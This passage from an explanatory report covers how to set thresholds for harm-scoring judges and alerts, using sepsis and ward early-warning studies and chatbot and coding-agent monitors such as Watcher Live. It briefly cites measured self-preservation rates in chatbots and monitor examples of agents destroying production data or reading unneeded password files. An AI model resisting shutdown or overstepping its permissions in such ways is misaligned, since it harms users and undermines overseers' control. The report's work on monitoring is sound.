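The 60% is also an overestimate. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the threshold of 14 would have caught only about 42% of the total.

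The method does not determine which target to choose. Wong and colleagues used 60% to make the sites comparable, not because missing 40% of sepsis cases is acceptable.

### Weighing costs

A company can instead work out the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a session is harmful, C_false the cost of reviewing a harmless session, and C_miss the cost of leaving a harmful one unreviewed. If the company reviews the session, its expected loss from a false alarm is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't, its expected loss from a miss is p × C_miss. It should review when the second loss is larger:

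p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives

p × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false

and therefore

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same rule for medical treatment, adds that the relative weight of the two errors is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients.

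C_miss should include only the harm that a review could prevent. Wynants and colleagues show this with a model that estimates the risk that a woman's ovarian tumour is cancerous. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors catch, and 5% for a woman who has unnecessary surgery. Catching a cancer therefore lowers the risk by 80 percentage points, not 95, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

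A threshold of 31% gave the fewest errors in their data. Their figures imply about 140 errors per 1,000 women at that threshold and about 240 at 6%. But the errors at 31% would lead to about 44 cases of death or severe illness, compared with about 18 at 6%, because more of those errors are missed cancers.

In the invented sample, acting above a 1% chance of harm means reviewing every session that scores 3 or more, and sessions that score 2 are exactly at break-even. A cut-off also implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Harm occurs in 16% of the sessions that score 6 and 30% of those that score 7, so a cut-off of 7 makes sense only if a miss is between about two and five times as bad as a false alarm, and few companies would defend that ratio for serious harm.

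Reliable figures for the consequences of each kind of error are rare. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking how many false positives people would accept to find one true case. Someone who would accept 16 unnecessary operations to detect one cancer has chosen a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 16), again about 6%. The question concerns only cases right at the threshold, which is easy to miss. A company that would read 19 harmless sessions to find one harmful one should set its threshold at 5%. It would then read only about four harmless sessions per harmful one on average, because most flagged sessions score well above the threshold.

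The choice of threshold also depends on who makes it. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients value outcomes differently, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more. A chatbot company pays for the reviews, while its users suffer most of the harm it misses. If the company counts only its own costs, it will probably set the threshold too high.

Finally, the rule assumes that all misses are equally harmful, which is rarely true. Suppose a company would do 1,000 reviews to prevent the loss of a database, but only three to prevent a nuisance. A 2% chance of losing the database then justifies a review, since the expected loss is equivalent to 20 reviews, while a 20% chance of the nuisance doesn't, since the expected loss is equivalent to only 0.6. The company may therefore need a separate threshold for each type of harm.

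### Net benefit and decision curves

Even at the best threshold, a judge may be no more useful than reviewing everything or nothing. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to test this for medical predictions. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

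The first term is the share of all cases that are true positives, and the second is the share that are false positives, multiplied by a weight w, which is the odds at the probability threshold. At a threshold of 5%, w is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one harmful session.

With a threshold score of 5, the invented company finds 41 harmful sessions and flags 159 harmless ones:

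net benefit = 41 ÷ 2,000 − (159 ÷ 2,000) × (1 ÷ 19) = 0.0205 − 0.0042 = 0.0163

The judge's net benefit is equivalent to finding 16 harmful sessions in every 1,000 with no false alarms. The net benefit is 0 for reviewing nothing and −0.022 for reviewing everything, so the judge is worth using.

A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of probability thresholds and plots the judge against the two simple policies, reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. At a threshold of 1%, the judge's net benefit is 0.023, compared with 0.019 for reviewing everything, a much smaller advantage. At 0.1%, the company should review even the sessions that score 1, so the judge adds nothing. People who disagree about how to weigh missed harms against unnecessary reviews can use the curve to see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

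Net benefit also helps when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, one of which had the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither AUROC nor calibration shows which model leads to better decisions about biopsies, but net benefit reflects both. Net benefit still assumes that somebody responds usefully to each true positive.

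### Fixing the workload

Some teams set the threshold by how many flags their reviewers can handle. They score recent ordinary cases and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number of flags within that limit. This needs no labelled cases, which is a great advantage when harm is rare. But these teams accept whatever sensitivity results, and they assume that they already have the right number of reviewers.

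Whole-number scores also make the method coarse. The invented company has time to review 120 sessions, but a threshold of 6 flags 110 and a threshold of 5 flags 200. Apollo Research points out that averaging several judges gives fractional scores, which allow thresholds in between.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared methods for choosing a cutoff in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, using data from 48,790 admissions to a South Korean hospital. They tested VC-MAES, a learned score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a ward patient will soon have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. They wanted 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, a range based on earlier studies.

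| Method | Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity plus specificity | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 |
| Alarm limit | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 |

Using the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value, led to a threshold so high that the alarm missed four in five events. Maximising sensitivity plus specificity led to almost twice the acceptable number of alarms. The compromise threshold of 29 gave its first warnings about half an hour later, on average, than a threshold of 15.

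Any threshold from 23 to 39 would have met the alarm limit, with sensitivity falling from 67% at 23 to 44% at 39. Jang and colleagues chose 29 by also requiring a specificity above 95%, which is another convention. Several of them work for the company that makes VC-MAES, and they didn't test whether the new threshold helped patients. Their method does lend some support to an older convention, however. For NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, it gave a threshold of 7, the score that triggers an emergency response in British hospitals.

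A team can set both a sensitivity target and a limit on false alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert for an emergency department in Utah. Clinicians wanted it to catch 80% of patients with severe sepsis and raise fewer than 15 false alerts a day. The team used older records to choose a cut-off of 0.05, then followed the alert for 15 months.

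| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 (the one in use) | 76.4% | 9.6 |
| 0.036 | 80.1% | 12.0 |
| 0.026 | 85.2% | 15.0 |
| 0.017 (highest sensitivity plus specificity) | 89.2% | 20.3 |

The alert stayed well within its limit on false alarms but missed its sensitivity target. A lower cut-off of 0.036 would have met both. It would have caught about 13 more of the 352 patients with sepsis, but with roughly 1,100 more false alarms, or about 84 for each extra patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often an alert leads to earlier treatment, since staff recognise some of these patients without it. Brown and colleagues had reason to be cautious about false alarms because an earlier alert had failed after its designers overestimated its performance.

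### Asking a panel of experts

Examiners often set pass marks with a method named after the American psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971:

1. A panel of experts agrees on what a candidate who only just deserves to pass can do.
2. For each question, every panellist estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly.
3. Each panellist adds up the estimates. On a four-question test, estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 suggest a pass mark of 2.6.
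4. The panel averages its members' marks, often after discussing them and seeing how real candidates performed.

A company would have to adapt the method, because a harm-severity score isn't a count of correct answers. Its experts could read transcripts without seeing the scores and pick out those that only just deserve a review. The threshold would be the judge's median score on these transcripts. If nine of them scored 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the threshold would be 6, and three of the nine would fall below it and go unreviewed.

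The method doesn't need cost figures, and it draws on people who know the harm well. It assumes that they agree on what deserves a review, which is doubtful because reviewers in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's pilot agreed only modestly on severity. Panellists who see one transcript at a time also can't tell how many thousands of others will score above the threshold. If the company changes its model judge, it has to rescore the borderline cases, but the experts don't need to read them again.

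### Cut-offs in tests of AI models

Researchers who use judge models to compare chatbots also need a cut-off, because they usually publish the share of conversations that fail. They often have weak reasons for the cut-off they choose.

Bloom counts a behaviour as present if the judge gives the conversation 7 or more out of 10. Anthropic gives no reason for choosing 7 in its announcement of the tool. It says its best judge agrees closely with people at the extremes of the scale, where agreement matters most because researchers often use thresholds to decide whether a behaviour is present. But that agreement doesn't show whether the judge can tell a 6 from a 7, which a cut-off of 7 requires. This matters less if few conversations score near 7, but it could still affect close comparisons, such as the self-preservation rates of 85% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

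*MHSafeEval* counts counselling dialogues that score 2 or more out of 5 as "clinically significant" failures, but its judge prompt labels a 2 as "Minimal Concern". In one example of a 2, a client says that colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counsellor acknowledges that exclusion hurts, then gently suggests considering other explanations. Therapists routinely ask clients to do this, so counting it as significant harm needs a better argument.

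Readers can't fix the problem by recounting with a cut-off of 3. In *MHSafeEval*, one model plays a client and tries to draw a harmful reply from the counsellor, and another revises the attack up to five times. The revisions stop as soon as a dialogue scores 2. Some of those dialogues might have reached 3 or 4 if the attack had continued, so the cut-off affected which dialogues were generated.

Apollo Research recommended no threshold in its study of coding-agent judges and left the choice to users because their tolerance for risk differs. But a product needs a default. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they happen. Simple rules settle some actions, and a cheap model screens the rest, passing some to a stronger model for the final decision. Both models use a default threshold of 6 out of 10, which customers can change.

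Apollo's threshold has more justification than those of the other two tools. Apollo tested different models and thresholds on 1,965 agent actions, most importantly ones with deliberately inserted failures, and weighed the results against cost and delay. The default settings stopped 93% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and none with a severity of 1 to 3. But these figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where a threshold of 6 is hardest to apply.

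A judge can agree well with the reference labels overall and still fail at a particular threshold. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three judges on a scale for attacks on AI agents, where 0 is benign. Each judge matched the reference level more than 85% of the time. But all three gave a 4 to every attack with a reference level of 6, because their scores reflected the worst single action and not the later step that escalated it. Any threshold above 4 would have missed all the level 6 attacks. One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also tended to score harmless cases 2 instead of 0, so a threshold of 2 would have caused false alarms.

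### When one point reorders two models

Moving the threshold by one point can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a judge scores 100 conversations with each model.

| Score | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 70 | 78 |
| 6 | 18 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 9–10 | 6 | 2 |

The failure rates then depend on where the researcher draws the line.

| Cut-off | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Which looks safer |
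|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 30% | 22% | B |
| 7 or more | 12% | 18% | A |
| 8 or more | 10% | 6% | B |

A researcher who published only the middle row could truthfully report that B fails 50% more often than A, even though A has more of the most severe conversations. A company that makes one of the chatbots would have an incentive to publish the row that makes its chatbot look best.

If one chatbot has a higher failure rate than another at every cut-off, the choice of cut-off can't change their ranking. Publishing the number of each chatbot's conversations at each score lets readers check this, and it takes almost no extra work because the judge has already produced the scores. Wynants and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers report a prediction model's results at several thresholds. Anyone who wants a single figure can choose the cut-off before seeing the results and explain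 the choice.

### Several tiers of response

With a single threshold of 7, a session that scores 7 gets the same response as one that scores 10, while a session that scores 6 gets none. Wynants and colleagues criticise this loss of information when doctors and patients have time to discuss an exact risk, but they accept risk groups in emergencies, when staff need a clear instruction quickly. Several tiers, like those of NEWS2, keep the instructions clear and lose less information than a single threshold.

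Watcher Live's rubric ties its scores to tiers of this kind.

| Severity | When the monitor can block the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Never | Ordinary edits and test runs |
| 4–6 | Only under strict settings | Reading a file of passwords that the task doesn't need |
| 7–8 | Under permissive settings too | Overwriting the history of code that colleagues share |
| 9–10 | Always | Destroying production data with no way to recover it |

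Level 7 covers actions that a careful user would want stopped even in low-stakes work. A customer can dispute that description more easily than a bare number. But a rubric that defines severity partly by whether a user would want the action stopped no longer measures harm alone. Apollo Research defines severity in this rubric as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals, so an action can score high before it has damaged anything.

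Each tier can have its own threshold, calculated from its own costs. Suppose the invented company's judge runs while agents are still working, and its scores imply the same probabilities of harm as before. Reviewing a harmless session wastes $20, and reviewing a harmful one saves $380 after paying for the review, so the company should review sessions when the probability of harm is above 20 ÷ (20 + 380), or 5%. Pausing a harmless session costs another $600 in lost work, while pausing a harmful one prevents $900 of damage that a later review could not, so the company should pause sessions when the probability is above 600 ÷ (600 + 900), or 40%.

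Under a two-tier system, the company would review sessions that score 5 to 7, and both review and pause those that score 8 or more. In the sample of 2,000 sessions, it would pause 30, of which 15 were harmful. If it used a single threshold for both responses, it would pause 200 sessions with a threshold of 5, or, with a threshold of 8, miss 26 harmful sessions that the two-tier system would send to review.

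Tiers also reduce the effect of small scoring errors near the top. If the judge scores a session 7 when it should be an 8, someone still reads it, although the agent keeps working in the meantime. If an error puts a session below the lowest threshold, nobody reads it unless the company also reviews a random sample of low-scoring sessions.

However, each extra threshold needs its own evidence, and the threshold for the most drastic response has the least. The pause threshold in this example is based on 30 sessions. That is too few to rule out that the true share of harmful sessions at a score of 8 is 35% instead of 46%, and at 35% the company should review those sessions without pausing them.

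## False alarms, missed cases and reviewers' workload

In the sample used to compare those thresholds, about 29 in every 1,000 sessions were harmful. The gravest harms are usually much rarer. Suppose that 100 in a million chatbot conversations contain grave harm, and that a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and flags 1% of harmless conversations, which is its false-positive rate (1 minus specificity).

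| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged conversations to find one that is harmful, a figure called the number needed to evaluate. At five minutes per conversation, one full-time reviewer would need about 21 weeks to read all the flagged conversations.

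For half of the flags to be right, the judge could make only 90 false ones:

false-positive rate = 90 ÷ 999,900 ≈ 0.009%

That is one mistake in about 11,000 harmless conversations. Better sensitivity would hardly help. If a judge caught all 100 harmful conversations but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

A test on a few hundred conversations is too small to show that a judge is this accurate. If a judge makes no false flags in n harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n, so n has to be about 33,000 to rule out a rate above 0.009%. A test of this size takes less work than it might seem, because people need to read only the conversations that the judge flags.

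### Adding a second judge

A company can have a second judge reread everything the first one flags, and send reviewers only the conversations that both flag. Suppose each judge catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads. Out of 100 harmful conversations, the first judge flags 90 and the second flags 81 of those, so the company misses 19 instead of 10. How much work this saves reviewers depends on how often the second judge repeats the first one's false alarms.

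| False alarms repeated | Harmful conversations sent to reviewers | Harmless conversations sent to reviewers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 81 | 5,000 | 2% |

The first row assumes that the second judge does as well on these conversations as on ordinary ones. It probably won't, because the first judge has already removed the easy cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people also discuss violence in fictional, historical and political contexts, and a murder scene from a novel could mislead both judges. Apollo Research's results suggest that a second judge from another company may repeat fewer of the first one's mistakes.

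Using two stages also costs less than using the stronger judge for everything. At the prices Apollo paid for coding sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 would cost $420,000 to read a million sessions. Having Gemini 3 Flash read them all and Opus read only the 10,089 that Flash flagged would cost about $44,000. OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model will assess, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

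The first judge's threshold should be low, because the second judge never scores the conversations that the first one misses. If the cheap judge caught 98 of the 100 harmful conversations by flagging 5% of the harmless ones, the second judge would pass on about 88 harmful conversations instead of 81, and the total cost would rise to about $61,000. If the second judge still repeated a tenth of the first judge's false alarms, reviewers would get 5,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000, though the additional false alarms would probably be easier for the second judge to reject.

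### One hospital stay or many predictions

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one case. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area and analysed the same scores in two ways. They based the alert figures on a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

In the first analysis, each stay counted once. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. In the second analysis, they checked each patient every hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight.

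| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The per-stay analysis makes the score look better for three reasons. A patient without sepsis whose score crosses 25 on three different days counts as only one false alert. If a patient develops sepsis, false alerts from earlier in the stay are not counted. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off an alert, since their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

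Neither ratio is exactly what clinicians would experience, because the model was running silently and one brief spike in a patient's score could count as an alert in two successive hourly checks. The gap between per-stay and per-prediction results was also unusually large at Tufts. In the four-system validation described in the previous section, which Tuttle and colleagues cite, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction. In another study, of a version trained on local patients, it was 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. Tufts used the standard version, which might have done better after local tuning.

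Counting stays can also make an alarm look more useful than it is. Gim and colleagues tested a learned score for predicting cardiac arrest within 12 hours in intensive care. They set its threshold so that it raised no more alarms than NEWS2 does at a threshold of 7. In 54% of admissions with an arrest, the score was already above the threshold when the 12-hour period began, and it first crossed the threshold a median of 72 hours before the arrest. A per-stay analysis could count such an alarm as a success, even though staff can't tell when to act from an alarm that has been on for three days.

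### Muting repeat alerts

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for a time after one fires, to avoid repeats. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after an alert. The AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute the drop to early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and silence the alerts closer to when treatment should start.

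Muting repeat alerts does less harm if staff keep watching the patient after the first one. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, tested alerts for a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. After an alert, they muted further alerts for that patient for 12 hours. They counted an emergency as caught if any alert came in the 24 hours before it. Under this rule, muting an alert in the last 12 hours before an emergency can't cause a miss, because the alert that started the muting came at most 12 hours earlier and so also falls within the 24 hours.

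A company that monitors conversations has to decide which later flags to mute after a reviewer dismisses one. Suppose a reviewer dismisses a flag on a user's dark joke, and the system then mutes all flags on that user for a day. If the user describes a real plan that evening, no reviewer will see it. The system could instead mute only scores at or below the dismissed one, so dismissing a joke that scored 5 wouldn't mute a later message that scored 8.

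### Scoring whole conversations or single messages

If a judge scores every message separately, a long conversation gives it many chances to make a mistake. With a false-positive rate of f per message, and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation of m messages is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 0.4% in a conversation of four messages, 4.9% in one of 50 and 39% in one of 500. The same judge could therefore meet a company's target for false flags in a homework app with short chats and miss it badly in a companion app where conversations run for weeks. Gim and colleagues avoided summarising whole hospital admissions for a similar reason: a score has more chances to cross the threshold during a longer stay.

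A judge's errors within one conversation are rarely independent, because the messages share a subject and a style, so false flags tend to cluster. Suppose a judge correctly flags 12 messages in eight harmful conversations and wrongly flags 240 messages in 40 harmless ones, mostly long horror stories. There are five false alarms for each true one when counting conversations, and 20 when counting messages. Reviewers have 48 items to read if they open each flagged conversation once, and 252 if they receive each flagged message separately.

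What counts as one case should depend on how reviewers work. If a reviewer reads the whole conversation after it ends, each conversation is one case. If the system can alert someone after any message, each possible alert is a case, and a fair test requires checking after each message whether harm follows soon afterwards. Researchers who instead take the highest score just before the harm in harmful conversations, and the highest score anywhere in harmless ones, repeat the per-stay method from Tufts.

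How much of a conversation the judge reads also affects the score. A judge that reads only one message can't detect that a threat belongs to a screenplay, or that 30 mild messages add up to a campaign to isolate someone from their family. Reading the whole conversation solves this, but a flag raised only at the end may come too late. A company can instead rescore the conversation so far after each message, which provides context and speed but adds another chance of a false alarm with every message.

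### Alarm fatigue

Staff who hear many false alarms respond less to the next one, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Gim and colleagues cite evidence that alarms that need no action slow the response to the next alarm. They also cite earlier studies of intensive care in which each bed produced about 187 audible monitor alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. In these studies, 89% of alarms for abnormal heart rhythms were false, only 15% of monitor alarms were clinically relevant, and fewer than 6% of all device alarms led staff to call a doctor.

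Transcript reviewers don't work with audible alarms, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them. But in the example at the start of this section, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding conversations known to be harmful to the queue and counting how many they catch.

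An alarm can also become intolerable without any change to its threshold. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the first patient with COVID-19 entered its hospital, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the original Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case.

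| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The study used the same threshold throughout and allowed at most one alert per patient per day. It didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. The extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even correct alerts take up nurses' time, which is scarce when a hospital is in crisis. Turning the alerts off solved the workload problem, but staff then got no warnings from the model about any patient.

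A company that sets its threshold by workload, as in the previous section, could have the same problem. If it releases its agent to new customers who do riskier work, the number of flags may double even if the judge hasn't changed. A threshold based on last month's sessions therefore can't guarantee a manageable number of flags, and the company needs a plan for days when there are more than reviewers can read. For example, they could read the highest-scoring sessions first and a random sample of the rest, which would at least give them an idea of what they were leaving unread.

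### Ward workload under NEWS

Early-warning scores on ordinary wards raise fewer false alarms. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) followed 511 frail older patients in three Belgian hospitals and compared NEWS with GEWS, a version for older people that adds pain and uses different cut-offs for the vital signs. The table shows how many alarms each trigger would raise and how many of the readings from the 12 hours before a deterioration it would flag.

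| Trigger | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Alarms per day on a full 24-bed ward | Number needed to evaluate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 36% |
| NEWS of 5 or more | 10.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 30% |
| GEWS of 4 or more, or any single 3 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 52% |
| GEWS of 5 or more, or any single 3 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 40% |
| GEWS of 5 or more | 8.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 36% |

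NEWS missed almost two-thirds of the readings that came before a deterioration, although its four alarms a day, one of them right, look manageable for a ward. The rule that a single measurement scoring 3 is enough for an alarm added about seven alarms per 100 patient-days under NEWS, and only around one in ten of these was right.

The real workload would be somewhat higher, because the analysis left out readings taken after a deterioration and those taken 12 to 24 hours before one. Alarms also counted as right when the patient needed urgent treatment, such as antibiotics or oxygen, but didn't die, move to intensive care or switch to palliative care. Such cases made up 91% of the deteriorations.

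Baeyens and colleagues recommend a GEWS of 5 or more without the single-measurement rule, but suggest that better-staffed hospitals could use the trigger with six alarms a day to catch more patients. The best trigger for a ward therefore depends partly on how many nurses it has.

### Comparing alarm counts at equal sensitivity

A low alarm count can mean that a monitor is accurate or that it misses most of the harm. The Belgian figures can make GEWS look better or worse than NEWS, depending on the threshold and rule used. With a threshold of 4 and the single-measurement rule, GEWS raises almost 50% more alarms than NEWS does under its usual rule, but it also catches far more cases. With a threshold of 5 and no single-measurement rule, GEWS raises about half as many alarms as NEWS does under its usual rule, with the same sensitivity of 36%. Only the second comparison shows which score separates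 patients better, because the two sensitivities are equal.

Mehta and colleagues tested P-WIN, a learned model, against the rule-based warning tool that their intensive care unit already used.

| | Emergencies caught | Alerts per patient-day |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tool | 38% | 0.10 |
| P-WIN at the same sensitivity | 38% | 0.03 |
| P-WIN with the same number of alerts | 66% | 0.10 |
| P-WIN at high sensitivity | 80% | 0.20 |

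At equal sensitivity, P-WIN cuts the alerts by about two-thirds. Raising its sensitivity from 38% to 80% multiplies its alerts by almost seven, to about ten per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might miss the change in sensitivity and conclude that P-WIN doubles the workload.

The size of the difference also depends on whether alerts or admissions are counted. At equal sensitivity, the existing tool flagged 9.4 admissions for each one with an emergency, and P-WIN flagged 6.0, a ratio of 1.6. The difference in alerts was larger, more than threefold, because the per-admission figure excludes repeated false alarms for the same child. These results come from old records at the hospital where the team built P-WIN, so P-WIN may do less well at other hospitals.

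A company can compare two judges even if nobody knows how many harmful cases exist. It runs both on the same conversations and has people review everything that either one flags. If each judge flags 40 harmful conversations, their sensitivities are equal, whether the total number of harmful ones is 45 or 400. The company can then choose the judge with fewer false flags.

OpenAI reported a comparison of this kind in November 2026, when it released a classifier for finding child sexual abuse material. The classifier is an image model, not a language model that applies a rubric, but its flags create the same kind of work for reviewers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said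 that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This largely follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes each flag 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be right.

A doubling in the share of correct flags could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. Two companies that tested the classifier early gave more concrete figures, although these measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the classifier was less accurate at invideo AI, because it isn't limited to high-confidence flags, a company may have reasons not to ban a user after a correct flag, and the two companies' users may upload abusive images at very different rates.

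### Who gets the false alarms and the misses

A single threshold can produce more errors for some groups of people than for others. At Tufts, the Epic model's performance per stay was similar for men and women and across racial groups, but differed sharply by age.

| Age | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34–69 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
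| Over 69 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

Patients over 69 accounted for about a quarter of the stays but roughly 60% of the false alarms. Younger patients had few false alarms, but the model missed most of their sepsis. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so the model's sensitivity in that group is uncertain. Even so, the overall sensitivity of 62% would mislead a doctor who mainly treats young adults.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it works, for its image classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, draw attention to the classifier's results by race. Its main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as showing Black children at least two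 and a half times as often.

The gap may be different in actual use, depending on how well the test images represent real ones. Rodriguez and colleagues add that racial categories used in the United States don't measure physical appearance, so we can't tell from the figures which feature of the images causes the misses. They also point out that other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better. A company that published only an average would have hidden this problem from readers and might have missed it too. Users of harm judges can check for similar gaps by measuring sensitivity separately for each language or age group, provided they have enough harmful cases in each.

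### Missing alerts to parents

Some monitors send their alerts to people outside the company. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a possible crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a 2026 test of these alerts. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.

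Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and played four teenagers who openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the conversations, which lasted from under five minutes to an hour, produced an alert. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced two alerts each. On the older account, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other came three days after it. On the other account, tested after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August, both alerts came within an hour of testing on the subject.

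The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI replied that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and updated its help page to say so. The institute checked its new accounts and found that some had passed the three-hour mark and others hadn't, and it stood by its interpretation.

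OpenAI's reply explains only some of the missing alerts. The number left unexplained depends on how many accounts were past three hours, which the institute doesn't report. If six were, the true chance of an alert could still plausibly be as high as 39%. The new accounts also used the free version of ChatGPT, while the accounts that produced alerts were on paid plans, so account history isn't the only possible reason for the difference. A better test would link new and old accounts of the same type a day in advance, then use the same script on both.

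The test shows why the unit of counting matters for missed cases as well as false alarms. On the two long-used accounts, psychiatrists had judged that ChatGPT should answer 792 of the prompts by pointing the teenager to help, and parents received four alerts. The difference of 788 is not a count of missed alerts, because a prompt can call for a helpline number without calling for a message to a parent, and few parents would want hundreds of notifications about the same crisis. Counting each new crisis once would be fairer, though a three-day delay would still be a serious failure by that count.

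The test also measured only missed alerts, so a system that notified parents after every message would have passed it. False alerts can do harm here too, since a teenager who gets into trouble over a misread joke may stop asking for help. Even a correct alert can be dangerous. One of the four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and telling him about the conversation could have made things worse.

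### Counts with no denominator

OpenAI publishes several other counts, but most can't show how many flags were wrong or how many cases its systems missed. The roughly 1,000 moderate ratings from its coding-agent monitor, described earlier, amount to at most one in 10,000 conversations, or about seven a day. Even if all of those flags were false, the false-positive rate at that level would be no more than about 0.01%, close to the rate needed in the example at the start of this section. A low workload is therefore achievable at this scale, but a monitor that missed nearly everything would also produce one, and the counts don't include an estimate of sensitivity.

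OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. In an earlier publication covering the first half of 2025, OpenAI said that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports. A rise in the count could therefore reflect more offenders, more uploads by the same offenders, better detection or more follow-ups.

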